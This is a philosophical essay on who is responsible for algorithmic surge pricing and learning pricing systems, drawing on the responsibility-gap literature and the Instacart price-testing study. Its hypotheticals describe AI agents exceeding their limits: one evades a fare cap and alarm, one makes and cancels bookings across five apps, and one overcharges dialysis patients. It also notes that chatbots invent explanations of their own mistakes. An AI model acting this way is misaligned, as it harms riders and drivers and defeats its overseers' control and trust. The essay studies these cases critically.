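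Their use of "accountable" is also unusual. A regional director who is accountable to the city council has to explain and justify the fare, while the accountable program only has to be repaired. Brey objects that moral agency has always been closely tied to responsibility, and suggests calling systems that come close to moral agency "quasi-moral agents". Fritz and colleagues would reserve even the word "agent" for humans, because they think only separate terms can adequately describe both human responsibility and the effects of computers.

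### Systems that learn, plan and act

Almost everyone in this debate was thinking of simpler technologies than today's AI. Suppose the platform replaces its formula with an AI agent, a system that works out for itself the steps to reach a goal. The managers tell it to keep waiting times below ten minutes and earn as much as it can. During the flood, it reads the weather warnings, considers capping fares, predicts that a cap would keep drivers at home, and charges $48. It can also write a paragraph explaining why it chose that fare.

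The managers did not know what the system would do, which is part of what is new here. Illies and Meijers warn against treating unpredictability as a sign of agency, although they leave open whether future machines might deserve to be called agents. Their warning seems right, since the weather is also unpredictable and is not an agent. A pricing system that only adjusts its multiplier to past results would satisfy Floridi and Sanders's condition of adaptivity, but it would be no closer than the old formula to satisfying Johnson's condition about intentions.

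Planning is a better reason to speak of agency, and recent philosophy makes that easier to accept. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have usually modelled agency on human intentional action, which makes it hard to say anything positive about more elementary kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency also allows that beings incapable of intentional action may be genuine agents. John Hyman's theory, which Bianchi discusses in *On Action and Integration*, is less demanding still, since it counts any causing of a change by a substance as an action. For Hyman, a human action is one that results from a person's cognitive and motor systems working together, a claim that Bianchi criticises.

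A theory like Hyman's implies that Peterson and Spahn are wrong to say that artefacts are not active in any reasonable sense. But it also implies that a rock that breaks a window is active, so we cannot use this kind of activity to decide what is to blame. The AI agent is a better candidate for agency than the rock because it compares alternatives against a goal. But, as with animals, having goals is not enough to make it morally responsible.

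The first of Brey's three criteria is the ability to deliberate about right and wrong, and in 2014 he thought most intelligent systems lacked it. Current AI agents can set out the moral considerations for and against a fare and may change the fare when someone objects, though people dispute whether this is deliberation or only resembles it. These agents also weaken his contrast between the speed bump and the police officer, because a manager can now argue with the pricing system. The second criterion is easy to meet, since people already expect software not to behave unethically. The third is responsibility itself, which he thinks even advanced systems lack because they have no free will and cannot feel praise or blame.

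Johnson would deny that the AI agent is free, since she holds that computers behave from necessity once people have made and deployed them. She adds that future systems, however independent they become, will still be products of human decisions. This second point can't settle the matter alone, because adults are also partly products of their parents' decisions, and we still hold them responsible. The argument from freedom is stronger, but it depends on what freedom is. If freedom requires that nothing earlier determined the choice, it is unclear whether people have it either. If freedom is the ability to recognise reasons and act on them, a machine might have it one day.

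The answer also depends on what blame is for. Brey describes two accounts, one on which we blame people because they deserve it and another on which we blame them to improve how they and others behave. On the first, it is hard to see how a system that cannot suffer or regret anything could deserve blame. On the second, telling the AI agent that it was wrong to charge $48 in a flood might work as well as telling an employee, but rewriting its instructions might work better, and nobody would call that blame. There is not yet a good reason to hold such a system morally responsible, although the case against doing so is weaker than the case against blaming a bomb.

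The managers' responsibility depends much less than one might expect on whether the software is a moral agent. Suppose they had ordered a cap, tested it carefully and set up an alarm, and the AI agent found a way around all three that no reasonable person would have anticipated. They would then be less to blame for the fare, because they could neither foresee nor prevent it. They would have the same excuse if lightning had damaged a server and disabled the cap, so they don't need to show that the software was a moral agent. Showing that it was one would not help managers who had never thought about a cap, because they would still be responsible even if the software were too.

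### What depends on the choice of view

Some of the disagreement is about words. Brey reports that in 2004 Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson called artefacts moral agents, for practical reasons, while placing the responsibility on the people who designed them. Two years later Johnson called computers "moral entities" and denied that they were moral agents. On both accounts, people are responsible for what the artefact does. People also treat Floridi and Sanders's "accountable" program and Brey's "moral factor" in much the same way, repairing or removing them rather than blaming them.

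The views differ in substance over how far to look beyond the person who acted. Someone who sees the surge software only as a tool might ask only what the managers wanted from it. Peterson and Spahn can ask more, because they accept that artefacts affect how we should judge people's actions. Illies and Meijers go further and make it a separate duty to consider what options a product leaves other people, and Verbeek adds a duty to consider how it affects their perception. An engineer with either duty has to think about the rider's lack of alternatives before anyone complains. Peterson and Spahn worry that attention to artefacts may distract us from the people behind them.

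That worry is most serious for Floridi and Sanders's version of accountability. If the platform deletes the multiplier the morning after the flood, it has imposed the heaviest sanction they propose for software. The rider still has no explanation or refund, and she can get them only from the company or the people who run it.

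## What consumers owe when they accept an algorithm's terms

The rider who wants an explanation and a refund tapped "accept" on the $48 fare, and when she installed the app she presumably accepted terms of service that let the platform change its fares and record her trips. Accepting the fare obligated her to pay it, unless the platform deceived or coerced her. But it doesn't settle whether she may still complain about the price, or whether she shares responsibility for the formula's effects on other people.

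### Why users might share responsibility

Steinberg (2019), in *Big Data and Personalized Pricing*, reports Juan Elegido's point that a buyer's consent to a price is evidence that the purchase was worthwhile to them. In Steinberg's example, Alex catches a limited offer and pays $4 for milk, while Bill misses it and decides to pay $20. Bill got the worse deal, but he knew the price and wanted the milk, so he seems to have no complaint. On this view, the rider who accepts an algorithm's price has no complaint either.

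Her acceptance also affects other people. Her request may raise the fare for the next person who opens the app. As long as riders pay 2.4 times the usual fare, the platform has little commercial reason to cap fares. If the pricing system learns from past sales, every fare that people accept in this flood is evidence that they will pay as much in the next one.

Nunan and Di Domenico add that consumers can do more than take or leave a price. They complain that customers are either missing from the literature on pricing ethics or passive in it. They describe buyers who try to "beat" the algorithm by putting off purchases until the price falls, clearing their cookies, or comparing prices on social media. People who can together influence a practice often have some responsibility for it, even if none of them could change it alone.

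### Complicity in other people's fares

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem for people who buy clothes and phones made under bad working conditions. In *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, Brock separates three questions: whether buyers are complicit in the injustice, whether their complicity is culpable if so, and what they should do about it. Being complicit doesn't imply being culpable.

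To be complicit is to be involved in a wrong that someone else commits. In *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, Lawford-Smith therefore first asks whether consumers are more than complicit, such as by being the principal wrongdoers. The rider is clearly not a principal wrongdoer, since she neither wrote the formula nor decided to leave it uncapped, but she did contribute money and demand.

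The comparison with clothing is weak in one respect, because someone who buys a cheap shirt gains from another person's low wages, whereas the rider pays the high price herself. People who pay a blackmailer keep blackmail profitable, but we don't usually call them his accomplices. If the rider is complicit in anything, it is in what happens to other riders, such as the one she outbids. But on the night of the flood both need the car, and her claim to it is as good as anyone's.

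By contrast, a man with a dry house who knows about the flood but still takes a car for a trivial errand may leave someone stranded to save himself a short wait. That is inconsiderate, but it would be just as inconsiderate if the app assigned cars by queue, so his fault has little to do with accepting an algorithm's terms.

In personalised pricing, the rider's neighbour is a closer counterpart to the buyer of the cheap shirt. Her higher fare might pay for his discount, in which case he would gain from the way the platform treats her. But he would be complicit only if he knew or should have known about it, and the app shows him only his own fare.

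### Young's social connection model

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) tries to explain how consumers could have responsibilities towards garment workers without being to blame for their conditions. She starts from the structure of the industry. The American retailer J.C. Penney, for example, had contracts with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A factory owner who pays too little can say that competitors would undercut him if he paid more, and the exporter who places the orders is under pressure from the brands.

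Young describes structural injustice as the combined result of many people's actions, mostly within accepted rules. It puts large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while giving others power or abundant resources, even if nobody intends this.

The usual way of assigning responsibility, which she calls the liability model, looks for an agent who caused a harm voluntarily and with enough knowledge. Young keeps this model for factory managers who break labour law or have workers beaten. She adds a social connection model, under which everyone who contributes to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to help change it. The two models differ in several ways:

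| | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Particular agents, which usually clears the rest | Everyone whose actions contribute |
| What counts as wrong | A departure from normal conditions | The normal conditions themselves may be unjust |
| Main direction | Backward: blame, punishment, compensation | Forward: changing a process that is still going on |

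In the longer version of the essay, Young (2006) adds that people can fulfill this responsibility only by acting collectively. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) describes it as political rather than moral or legal, because consumers do nothing morally wrong when they buy the clothes. In the terms used here, it is forward-looking, and having it does not make anyone blameworthy.

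Under the liability model, we would ask who left out the cap in the flood case. Under Young's model, we would also ask why residents without cars had to depend on a taxi app to get out. Esade's *The problems with pricing algorithms* warns that during political unrest, taxi and flight fares can rise above what the people who most need to get to safety can afford. If this keeps happening to the same groups, it fits Young's definition fairly well. A grocery app that charges some shoppers 50 cents more for crackers does not, so Young's duty applies only to some uses of pricing algorithms.

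*Young's Social Connection Model and Corporate Responsibility* suggests that Young's model is in many ways better suited to app-based platforms than looking for blameworthy people and their past actions. That may be true of the platform economy as a whole, but the model should not replace blame in the surge case, where particular managers made a specific decision. Otherwise, a platform could announce that "we all share responsibility" for emergency fares and do nothing more.

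Young's model may also assign too little blame to ordinary people. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that it plays down the culpability of American voters, as a political collective, for continuing the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush. A similar case could arise if a city voted on capping fares in emergencies, and some residents voted no because they could afford $48 and liked getting a car quickly. Their poorer neighbours could reasonably blame them, because they would have done more than take part in a structure.

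Most riders have only a modest duty. Young, drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, says that people who are better placed to change a structure have greater obligations to do so. A regular customer with free time and his own car can reasonably be expected to answer the city's consultation on fares or support a campaign for a cap. Someone who can barely afford the bus owes less, and both owe less than the platform's managers, who could add the cap themselves.

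### What shoppers can detect

Even a modest duty requires consumers to have some idea of what the algorithm is doing. In the Blog of the APA's *Will Pricing Algorithms Spell the End of the Fair Market Price?* (2026), Alexandra Frye compares two visits to a market stall. On the first, the vendor guesses that she is a tourist and starts high, but she can guess things about him too and can try the next stall. On the second, the vendor knows her income, her hotel, what she has paid for similar things and how much she hates haggling. The next stall has the same information and quotes the same price, so she has no reference price to compare it with. Frye adds that few companies seem to price this way so far, although the research is patchy.

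Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a study of the grocery delivery service Instacart, shows how hard it is for shoppers to notice even a simpler practice. The advocacy group ran five tests with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union in September 2025. In each test, volunteers filled their online carts with the same 18 to 20 items from the same store at the same time, and sent in screenshots of the prices. Four tests took place over video calls and one in a conference room in Washington, D.C. Of the 437 people who submitted prices, 193 supplied data complete and accurate enough to use.

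About 74 per cent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 per cent. One Washington store's eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79 a dozen, depending on the shopper. Totals for the same basket differed by about 7 per cent on average. In Seattle, 8 per cent of the volunteers saw the lowest total, $114.34, while others saw totals of up to $123.93.

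The researchers calculated that such differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. That is 7 per cent of what Instacart estimates such a family spends on groceries, so the family would lose that much only if it kept getting the expensive basket. Instacart said it assigned customers to prices at random, in which case most families would get a mixture of high and low prices.

The study does not show that Instacart personalised its prices. The researchers checked whether age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart explained the prices people saw, and found only small, statistically insignificant differences. They had no shopping histories for the Safeway tests, and their volunteers did not represent the American population. Instacart said that its price tests used no personal data, although brands advertising on its platform might use behavioural data to choose discounts.

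The study is better evidence about what shoppers can know. Instacart told retailers on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." A shopper who checked her screen carefully would still have seen only one price for the eggs. To find the others, people had to agree to shop at the same time and then compare screenshots.

Some of the information on the screen could also mislead. Everyone at one Washington store saw ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 for others. Showing the usual $20 fare beside the $48 therefore helps the rider only if the platform reports the usual fare honestly, and she can't easily check that.

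Soon after the study came out, The Packer's *Instacart Ends AI-driven Price Experiments After Criticism* carried a Reuters account of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation into the pricing tool. On 22 December, Instacart said it was ending the tests (Fortune, 2025). Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) credits the study with a backlash on social media and action in Congress. Instacart said it ended the tests in response to customer feedback. According to Chain Store Age, the decision was separate from the company's $60 million settlement with the FTC, which partly concerned free trials that automatically became subscriptions.

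This is some evidence that consumers can change a pricing practice together, as Young, and Nunan and Di Domenico, suggest. But it is hard to separate the influence of angry customers from that of the investigation, and the volunteers needed organisations to recruit hundreds of people and analyse the results. The volunteers fulfilled the duty Young describes, but it would be unreasonable to blame the millions of other shoppers for not discovering the tests on their own.

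### Responsibility for one's data

Afrouzi (2026), in the workshop draft *Against Data Driven Price Discrimination*, gives a reason not to demand that users who help to train a pricing system be careful about what they teach it. When sellers set prices from people's online behaviour, any search or message might raise the price of something later. Someone who looks up Czechia on a map has to wonder whether sellers will take her for an emigrant with family there or a travelling businesswoman, and what each guess would cost her. Recommending a Czech novel to a friend might affect the friend's prices too.

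Afrouzi concludes that such pricing makes a kind of paranoia rational and discourages people from reading, speaking and acting freely. A duty to manage one's data would make this worse, because conscientious people would have to worry about everyone else's prices as well as their own. The duty would also be nearly impossible to fulfil, since users can't tell which of their actions matter. The firm knows which data it feeds into the system, so it should be responsible for handling them carefully.

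Afrouzi's worry depends on sellers using a wide range of data in ways that buyers can't follow. A student discount also uses personal information, but students don't have to avoid looking at maps to get it. The surge formula uses no personal data, so riders have no reason to hide theirs.

### Whether a buyer can refuse

Even a fully informed buyer may have no good alternative. Steinberg considers a future in which firms know the most each customer would pay, the reservation price, and charge exactly that. There are arguments in favour of this. Suppose Bill would pay up to $20 for milk and Alex only $4. If the seller charges everyone $5, Alex goes without. With personalised prices, both get milk and the seller takes in $24 instead of $5.

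Steinberg objects that buyers would no longer gain anything from the market beyond the goods themselves. If Bill is willing to pay $20 and the price is $5, he has $15 left to spend on something new, but if the price is $20 he has nothing left over. He can't shop around either, because in a market with few sellers the others will also charge him the most he will pay. He must either pay that price or go without, and Steinberg thinks this unfairly defeats one of the purposes of a market.

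Knowing how the seller set his price would not by itself mean that Bill accepts it freely. Steinberg imagines a message telling him that his DVDs cost $40 because that is what he would pay, while Alex will get hers for $16. Bill would then understand the price but still have nowhere else to buy the DVDs, so disclosure laws can give him only limited help.

The conclusion applies only where sellers have enough market power to keep rivals from undercutting them. Economists also disagree about the harm. Pricing from consumer data may help some buyers, such as Alex, who can now afford milk. Miller's *Researchers Decode the Welfare Effects of Pricing Algorithms* describes a paper in which Ali Shourideh, Maryam Farboodi and Nima Haghpanah challenge the assumption that such pricing is inherently harmful and look for the market conditions that determine whether it does harm.

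Steinberg's argument helps explain what the rider can and can't complain about. If she would have paid up to $480 to escape the flood, a fare of $48 leaves her far better off than staying. A platform that knew her limit and charged $480 would have taken that gain. She couldn't safely refuse either fare, and refusing would barely affect the platform, since someone else would take the car.

Firms can make consent more meaningful in ordinary conditions. Nunan and Di Domenico recommend telling customers which data affect their prices and letting them opt out, and they cite evidence that people accept the use of their data more readily if they have opted in. They also suggest giving customers an "illusion of control", for example by letting them change some variables. A customer who can lower her price this way has some actual control. But if changing a variable only makes her feel better, it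 can't make her responsible for anything, and a firm that later pointed to her "choice" would be hiding the choice it made itself.

### Drivers who accept the fare and drivers who cause it

The driver is also a user of the app. He accepted its terms when he signed up and accepted the $48 trip when it appeared on his phone. He has nothing to apologise for, because the app fixes the fare and refusing the trip would have left the rider in the rain. Like a regular rider, he may have a forward-looking duty to support a fairer system, and his knowledge of floods and fares would be useful to its designers.

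Suppose that on a quiet evening, forty ride-hailing drivers parked near a station agree to log off at the same moment. The app's pricing formula registers a shortage and raises the fare multiplier to 2.4. Ten minutes later the drivers log back on and collect $36 for trips that would have paid $15. They meet all the usual conditions for blame, because they understand the formula well enough to exploit it, intend the higher fare and could have stayed logged on. No driver can say that his part was too small to matter, since the plan works only because each of them joins in.

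Drivers might reply that the platform sets their pay without consulting them and that this is their only bargaining power. That is a serious grievance, and it could justify an open strike. Strikers also withhold their labour to get more money, but they make a demand the platform can answer and warn riders in time to make other plans. The forty drivers fake a shortage and charge riders for it, though riders had no part in setting drivers' pay. Doing this during a flood would be much worse, because it would take cars away from people in danger.

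The platform remains responsible for a formula that forty people with phones can manipulate. It also earns an extra $7 on each trip, so managers who notice the pattern and ignore it are profiting from a shortage they know is false, though this doesn't make the drivers any less at fault.

Riders who try to beat the algorithm can also harm others, though less seriously. Nunan and Di Domenico point out that people with fewer online connections, including vulnerable groups, might pay more when better-informed customers share their tricks. Telling friends when fares usually drop is harmless enough, but requesting a car under several accounts to manipulate the formula would be closer to what the forty drivers did.

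### When an AI agent does the accepting

An AI shopping agent searches, compares and buys on a person's behalf. Suppose a rider tells her agent, "Get me home as soon as you can, for up to $60." The agent accepts a $48 fare while she is packing, and she learns the price afterwards. She authorised a fare of up to $60, so she should pay it. But the purchase is weaker evidence that she found the fare worthwhile than if she had accepted it herself, because she never compared paying $48 with staying another hour.

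By using the agent, she has become a small-scale deployer. Like the platform's managers, she chose an objective and a limit instead of a price. If she had set no limit and the agent had paid $480, she would have been careless in much the same way as they were, though mostly with her own money rather than other people's.

A consumer's software agent can harm other people. To get her a car quickly, it might request one from each of five ride-hailing apps, take the first to arrive and cancel the rest. Four drivers would make a wasted trip, and the false requests could raise fares for her neighbours. If she told the agent to do this, or knew that it did and kept using it, she is to blame. If it did so without her instruction and she had no reason to suspect it, the company that built it is mainly responsible, because it should have tested how the agent behaves when cars are scarce. Once she found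 out, she would have a duty to change the agent's instructions.

Such an agent could give buyers back some of what Frye fears they will lose. It could check many sellers in seconds and detect that $48 is 2.4 times the usual fare. But the rider has also given it the most she will pay, $60. If it passes that figure to the platform, the platform no longer has to estimate her reservation price. The agent's maker therefore owes her confidentiality, and should tell her if a platform pays the maker for bookings. She can't be expected to discover either problem from a message saying her car is on its way.

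### Who is to blame and who is wronged

Users are to blame when they knowingly shift a burden onto someone else and have a reasonable alternative. The forty drivers did this, and so would a rider who let her agent hold cars she didn't need. Tapping "accept" alone does not meet that standard. If it did, nearly everyone who buys anything online would be to blame, and blame would no longer distinguish people who behaved badly from everyone else.

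Regular customers who know roughly how surge pricing works, and drivers who take the fares they are offered, have only a forward-looking duty, which becomes stronger as they learn more. A shopper who has read about the Instacart tests has more reason to send researchers her screenshots the next time they ask.

If the fare was unfair, the rider in the flood was wronged and shares no blame. She could not see the multiplier, had no safe way to refuse and contributed to the shortage only by needing a ride. An Instacart shopper who saw the higher prices lost much less, but she can still object that the company experimented on her without telling her, even if it chose her at random. Once the rider is safe, she may also share the other customers' duty to press for a cap, but the platform can't make her refund depend on whether she does.

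## The view that some decisions leave nobody responsible

In the surge case, there has always been somebody to hold responsible, usually the managers who left the multiplier uncapped. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that nobody will be responsible for what some machines do, because no one controls them well enough to deserve the blame.

### Matthias's argument

People normally divide responsibility for a machine between its maker and its operator. The operator has control because she can learn from the manual what the machine will do. People know how a candle behaves without a written manual, so a man who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Occasionally nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes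 to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, the technician is not at fault, and society shares the cost.

Matthias thinks machines that learn will make such cases common. His argument has five steps:

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what a machine does unless they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use, in response to its surroundings.
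3. Neither its maker nor its operator can therefore predict or control everything it does.
4. So for some of its actions, it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.
5. Society must therefore stop using such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

He adds that giving up the machines is unrealistic because tasks such as traffic control and planetary exploration are too complex for fixed programs.

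Matthias supports the second and third steps by describing how the programmer's job has changed. Programmers used to write rules that they could inspect and correct. A neural network instead stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights, so people can test how it behaves but can't read off what it has failed to learn. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts to the results, and it continues to do so after people start using it.

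One of his examples is a group of lifts in an office tower. Idle lifts should wait on the 34th floor during a week-long conference there, then stop doing so when it ends. They can learn this only by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Suppose they strand an executive for half an hour and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

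Human supervision often doesn't solve the problem, because the machine may work too fast for its supervisor or have more information. Matthias describes software that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, and that would be unnecessary if an expert were there to check every result.

The argument does not apply to the surge formula, because the formula never changes and an engineer can work out what it will do in a flood. But suppose the platform replaces it with a system that tries different multipliers and learns which fares riders accept. The managers can't predict its next fare, but they can still cap it, just as a lift company could make its lifts answer any call that has waited five minutes. The managers therefore decide how large the system's mistakes can be.

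The argument is more convincing for harms that no obvious limit would prevent. Even with the multiplier capped at 1.5, the system might learn that people leaving a dialysis clinic nearly always accept the fare, and charge them $30 every afternoon for a $20 trip. No single fare looks unusual, and nobody programmed the system to single out patients. Pricing systems that learn to keep prices high without an agreement between sellers raise a similar problem.

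### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps. They also point out that large organisations can create such gaps without software that learns.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed for a wrong | An avoidable car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
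| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
| Public accountability | Public officials' ability to explain their actions to a public forum | A government that bases decisions on a private company's AI system |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability or will to fulfil it | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits of AI |

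The managers are culpable for the $48 fare because they could have capped it. Perhaps nobody would be culpable for the clinic fares if the managers had tested the system carefully and had no reason to suspect the pattern.

Both cases create a gap in moral accountability. The driver can't tell the rider why she is paying $48, and a customer service clerk probably can't either. The company could solve this for the fixed formula by telling its staff how it works, but with the learning system, even the engineers may not know why patients pay more.

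A gap in public accountability can arise only when a public body is involved. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry about governments whose officials have lost discretion to programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors who can't or won't explain their mistakes. The platform is a private company, so its fares do not create this gap. They would if the city had made the platform part of its evacuation plan and officials could not tell residents how it set fares.

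The gap in active responsibility is the easiest to find at the platform. If the engineers think floods are the managers' business, and the managers think the multiplier is a technical matter, nobody prepares for a flood. This differs from a gap in culpability, where nobody can fairly be blamed. The engineers and managers had a duty and neglected it, which is a reason to blame them after the flood. A gap in active responsibility may therefore be evidence that there is no gap in culpability.

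Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager who sincerely believes that her product benefits the public and that its side effects are not her concern. By Dennis Thompson's standard, these beliefs would excuse her only if she had not been negligent in forming them.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci dispute Matthias's third step, that makers and operators inevitably lose control of a learning machine. They think people can keep enough control if they design the organisation around the machine as carefully as the machine itself. They call this "meaningful human control", a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. It has two conditions, tracking and tracing, which apply to the machine together with the people and rules around it. An engineer might instead say that a person controls a machine if its behaviour reliably follows from hers.

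Tracking means that this whole system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The original surge system fails this condition because it responds to the numbers of riders and drivers but not to the flood, which most people would consider a reason to limit fares. The software does not have to understand that reason. If a duty manager received flood warnings and lowered the cap, the system as a whole would meet the condition without any change to the formula.

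Whether a system tracks human reasons depends on whose reasons are relevant. If the managers wanted to profit from floods, the $48 fare would track their reasons perfectly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend listing everyone involved in designing, controlling, regulating and using a system, and asking how far its behaviour reflects, or should reflect, their reasons. Deciding how far it should reflect them requires a moral judgement about how much weight riders' interests deserve, which tracking does not provide.

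Tracing means that for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use knows enough about what the system can and can't do. The same person must also be aware that others may legitimately hold her responsible for that action, and be able to fulfil that responsibility.

At the platform, an engineer understands the formula but thinks emergency fares are not her job. The regional director knows she will have to answer for those fares but does not understand the formula. The company has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, but no one person does, so tracing fails. Training the director to understand the formula would help, but giving a clerk an "approve" button would not.

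In the clinic case, tracing requires someone who knows that a learning system can single out vulnerable people without instructions, and whose job includes checking for this. That person does not have to predict that it will happen at this clinic. This seems a good answer to Matthias, because people can know this about a system even when they can't foresee its next action. This requirement also explains why Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that more explainable software would be enough. Specialists might work out months later why the patients paid more, but that would not have helped anyone prevent the overcharging.

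### Tigard's denial that there is a gap

The philosopher Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility for a machine's action to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, the demand for someone to blame has no basis, so nothing is missing. Tigard can therefore accept that sometimes nobody is responsible, as Matthias's fourth step implies, and still deny the gap in the fifth.

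He seems right about blame. When lightning damages a server, nobody thinks there ought to be a culprit. But the patients at the clinic can reasonably want more than a culprit, such as an explanation of why they paid extra, a refund and assurance that it won't happen again. The dilemma does not show that these demands are unfounded.

Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, follows the philosopher David Shoemaker in distinguishing answerability, which is being open to the question of why one did something, from other kinds of responsibility. He grants that very often nobody deserves punishment for a technological harm, but he suggests designing some devices, such as personal AI programs, to recognise and respond to people's demands for answers. He does not think machines can be answerable in the full human sense, and he says there are often good reasons to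 still hold people responsible.

If the fare app showed a patient the message "Riders here usually accept this price", it would reveal the pattern but not justify it. Somebody at the company would still have to say whether charging patients more is acceptable. The app's explanation might also be false. Vallor and Vierkant (2024) point out in *Find the Gap* that chatbots often make things up when asked to explain their own mistakes.

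Vallor and Vierkant question Matthias's first step, arguing that people also lack full knowledge and control of their decisions. Psychological research, some of it disputed, suggests that people have less control over their decisions than they suppose and often don't know their real reasons, yet we still hold one another responsible. If imperfect knowledge and control were enough to create a responsibility gap, there would be such gaps throughout ordinary life.

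Vallor and Vierkant think Tigard does not explain what justifies holding people responsible under these conditions. Their explanation, which draws on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, is that the practice makes people more responsible agents over time. This works only if people are vulnerable to the complaints of those they affect. Software is not vulnerable in this way, and the people who run it are often shielded too. Vallor and Vierkant call this a vulnerability gap.

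The angry rider, for instance, can complain to the driver or fill in a form, but the complaint doesn't reach the manager who could change the multiplier. The platform could narrow this gap without understanding its software any better, perhaps by having its pricing managers take some calls from riders. But that would help only if the managers had a reason to act on what they heard.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

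Eight years before Matthias's article, Helen Nissenbaum had offered a different diagnosis. She feared that nobody would step forward to answer for harms involving computers, sometimes because people were genuinely puzzled about who was to blame and sometimes because they were avoiding blame. She identified four barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues explain what each one obscures or breaks:

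| Barrier | Its effect | A possible example after the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Obscures who caused the harm | The engineers, the managers and the vendor all point to one another |
| Bugs taken as inevitable | Obscures that an error was somebody's fault | The vendor says all software behaves oddly in unusual conditions |
| The computer as scapegoat | Obscures which people should answer | A spokesperson says the algorithm set the fare |
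| Ownership without liability | Cuts accountability off from blame | The vendor's licence disclaims all responsibility for fares |

The third barrier is close to agency laundering, though people can also blame a computer by honest mistake.

All four barriers arise partly from practices that people could change. The platform could record who approved the multiplier, and legislators could restrict disclaimers. Cooper and colleagues discuss standards of care, which engineers and critics can use to judge errors, as well as audits and research on whether a model behaves as expected in unlikely conditions, such as a simulated flood. Nissenbaum's diagnosis fits the $48 fare better than Matthias's, because some people meet the conditions for blame and the difficulty is getting them to answer.

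The two diagnoses conflict most directly over errors. Matthias says errors are a feature of reinforcement learning, not merely a flaw in the product. Nissenbaum regards the inevitability of bugs as an excuse that erodes accountability. Both have a point. A system that learns fares by trial and error will sometimes charge too much, but it does not have to experiment on people escaping a flood or try a multiplier of 2.4. Developers and managers can decide when the system experiments and how far it may raise fares. They are excused, at most, for the errors that remain after they set reasonable limits.

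Since accountability does not require blame, Matthias's argument could succeed in full and the platform would still have to explain the clinic fares.

In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) writes that accountability gaps arise when people disagree about who owes an account to whom, or when those who owe one systematically fail to give it. He cites a study that found the World Bank remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. A pricing system can have the same fault if its managers get detailed revenue reports while riders see only the fare.

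### Choosing to deploy an unpredictable system

An obvious reply to Matthias is that the people who deployed the machine are responsible because they knew it was unpredictable. Vallor and Vierkant trace this reply to Himmelreich and Johnson. It accepts the third step of his argument but denies that the fourth follows. Although nobody controlled the individual fares outside the clinic, the managers controlled whether a learning system set fares at all.

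Matthias partly anticipates this in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He regards that as a separate point, however, and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci go further and would blame a military commander who consciously deploys an unpredictable system that then unlawfully kills civilians, provided the commander had enough knowledge and training. They would also blame a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They think it more controversial to blame technology developers, who have less power over such decisions.

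The usual answer is that refusing to use unpredictable systems would mean losing their benefits. Matthias's cancer software is deliberately built to avoid missing cancers, even though this means wrongly alarming some healthy people. If the alternative is no diagnosis at all, deploying it may well be right. The people who deploy it are responsible for that choice and should be able to defend it. But if their defence succeeds, nobody is to blame when the software alarms a healthy patient.

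Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, find it acceptable that some decisions leave nobody responsible. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates that. Simpson and Müller would tolerate the same with AI, provided that people reduce the total risk, minimise the risk to each person and keep failures as rare as technically feasible. They accept that there are gaps in culpability but deny that these are a moral problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some of these gaps are acceptable. But they object that the dispute is about what counts as reasonable care with AI, and that a standard of technical feasibility could leave the decision to engineers.

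The platform has a weaker defence than the makers of the cancer software, since it already had a working formula that could be capped. Its managers would have to show that the learning system offers riders and drivers something the formula didn't, and that this is worth the risk of strange fares. A rise in the platform's revenue would not be enough.

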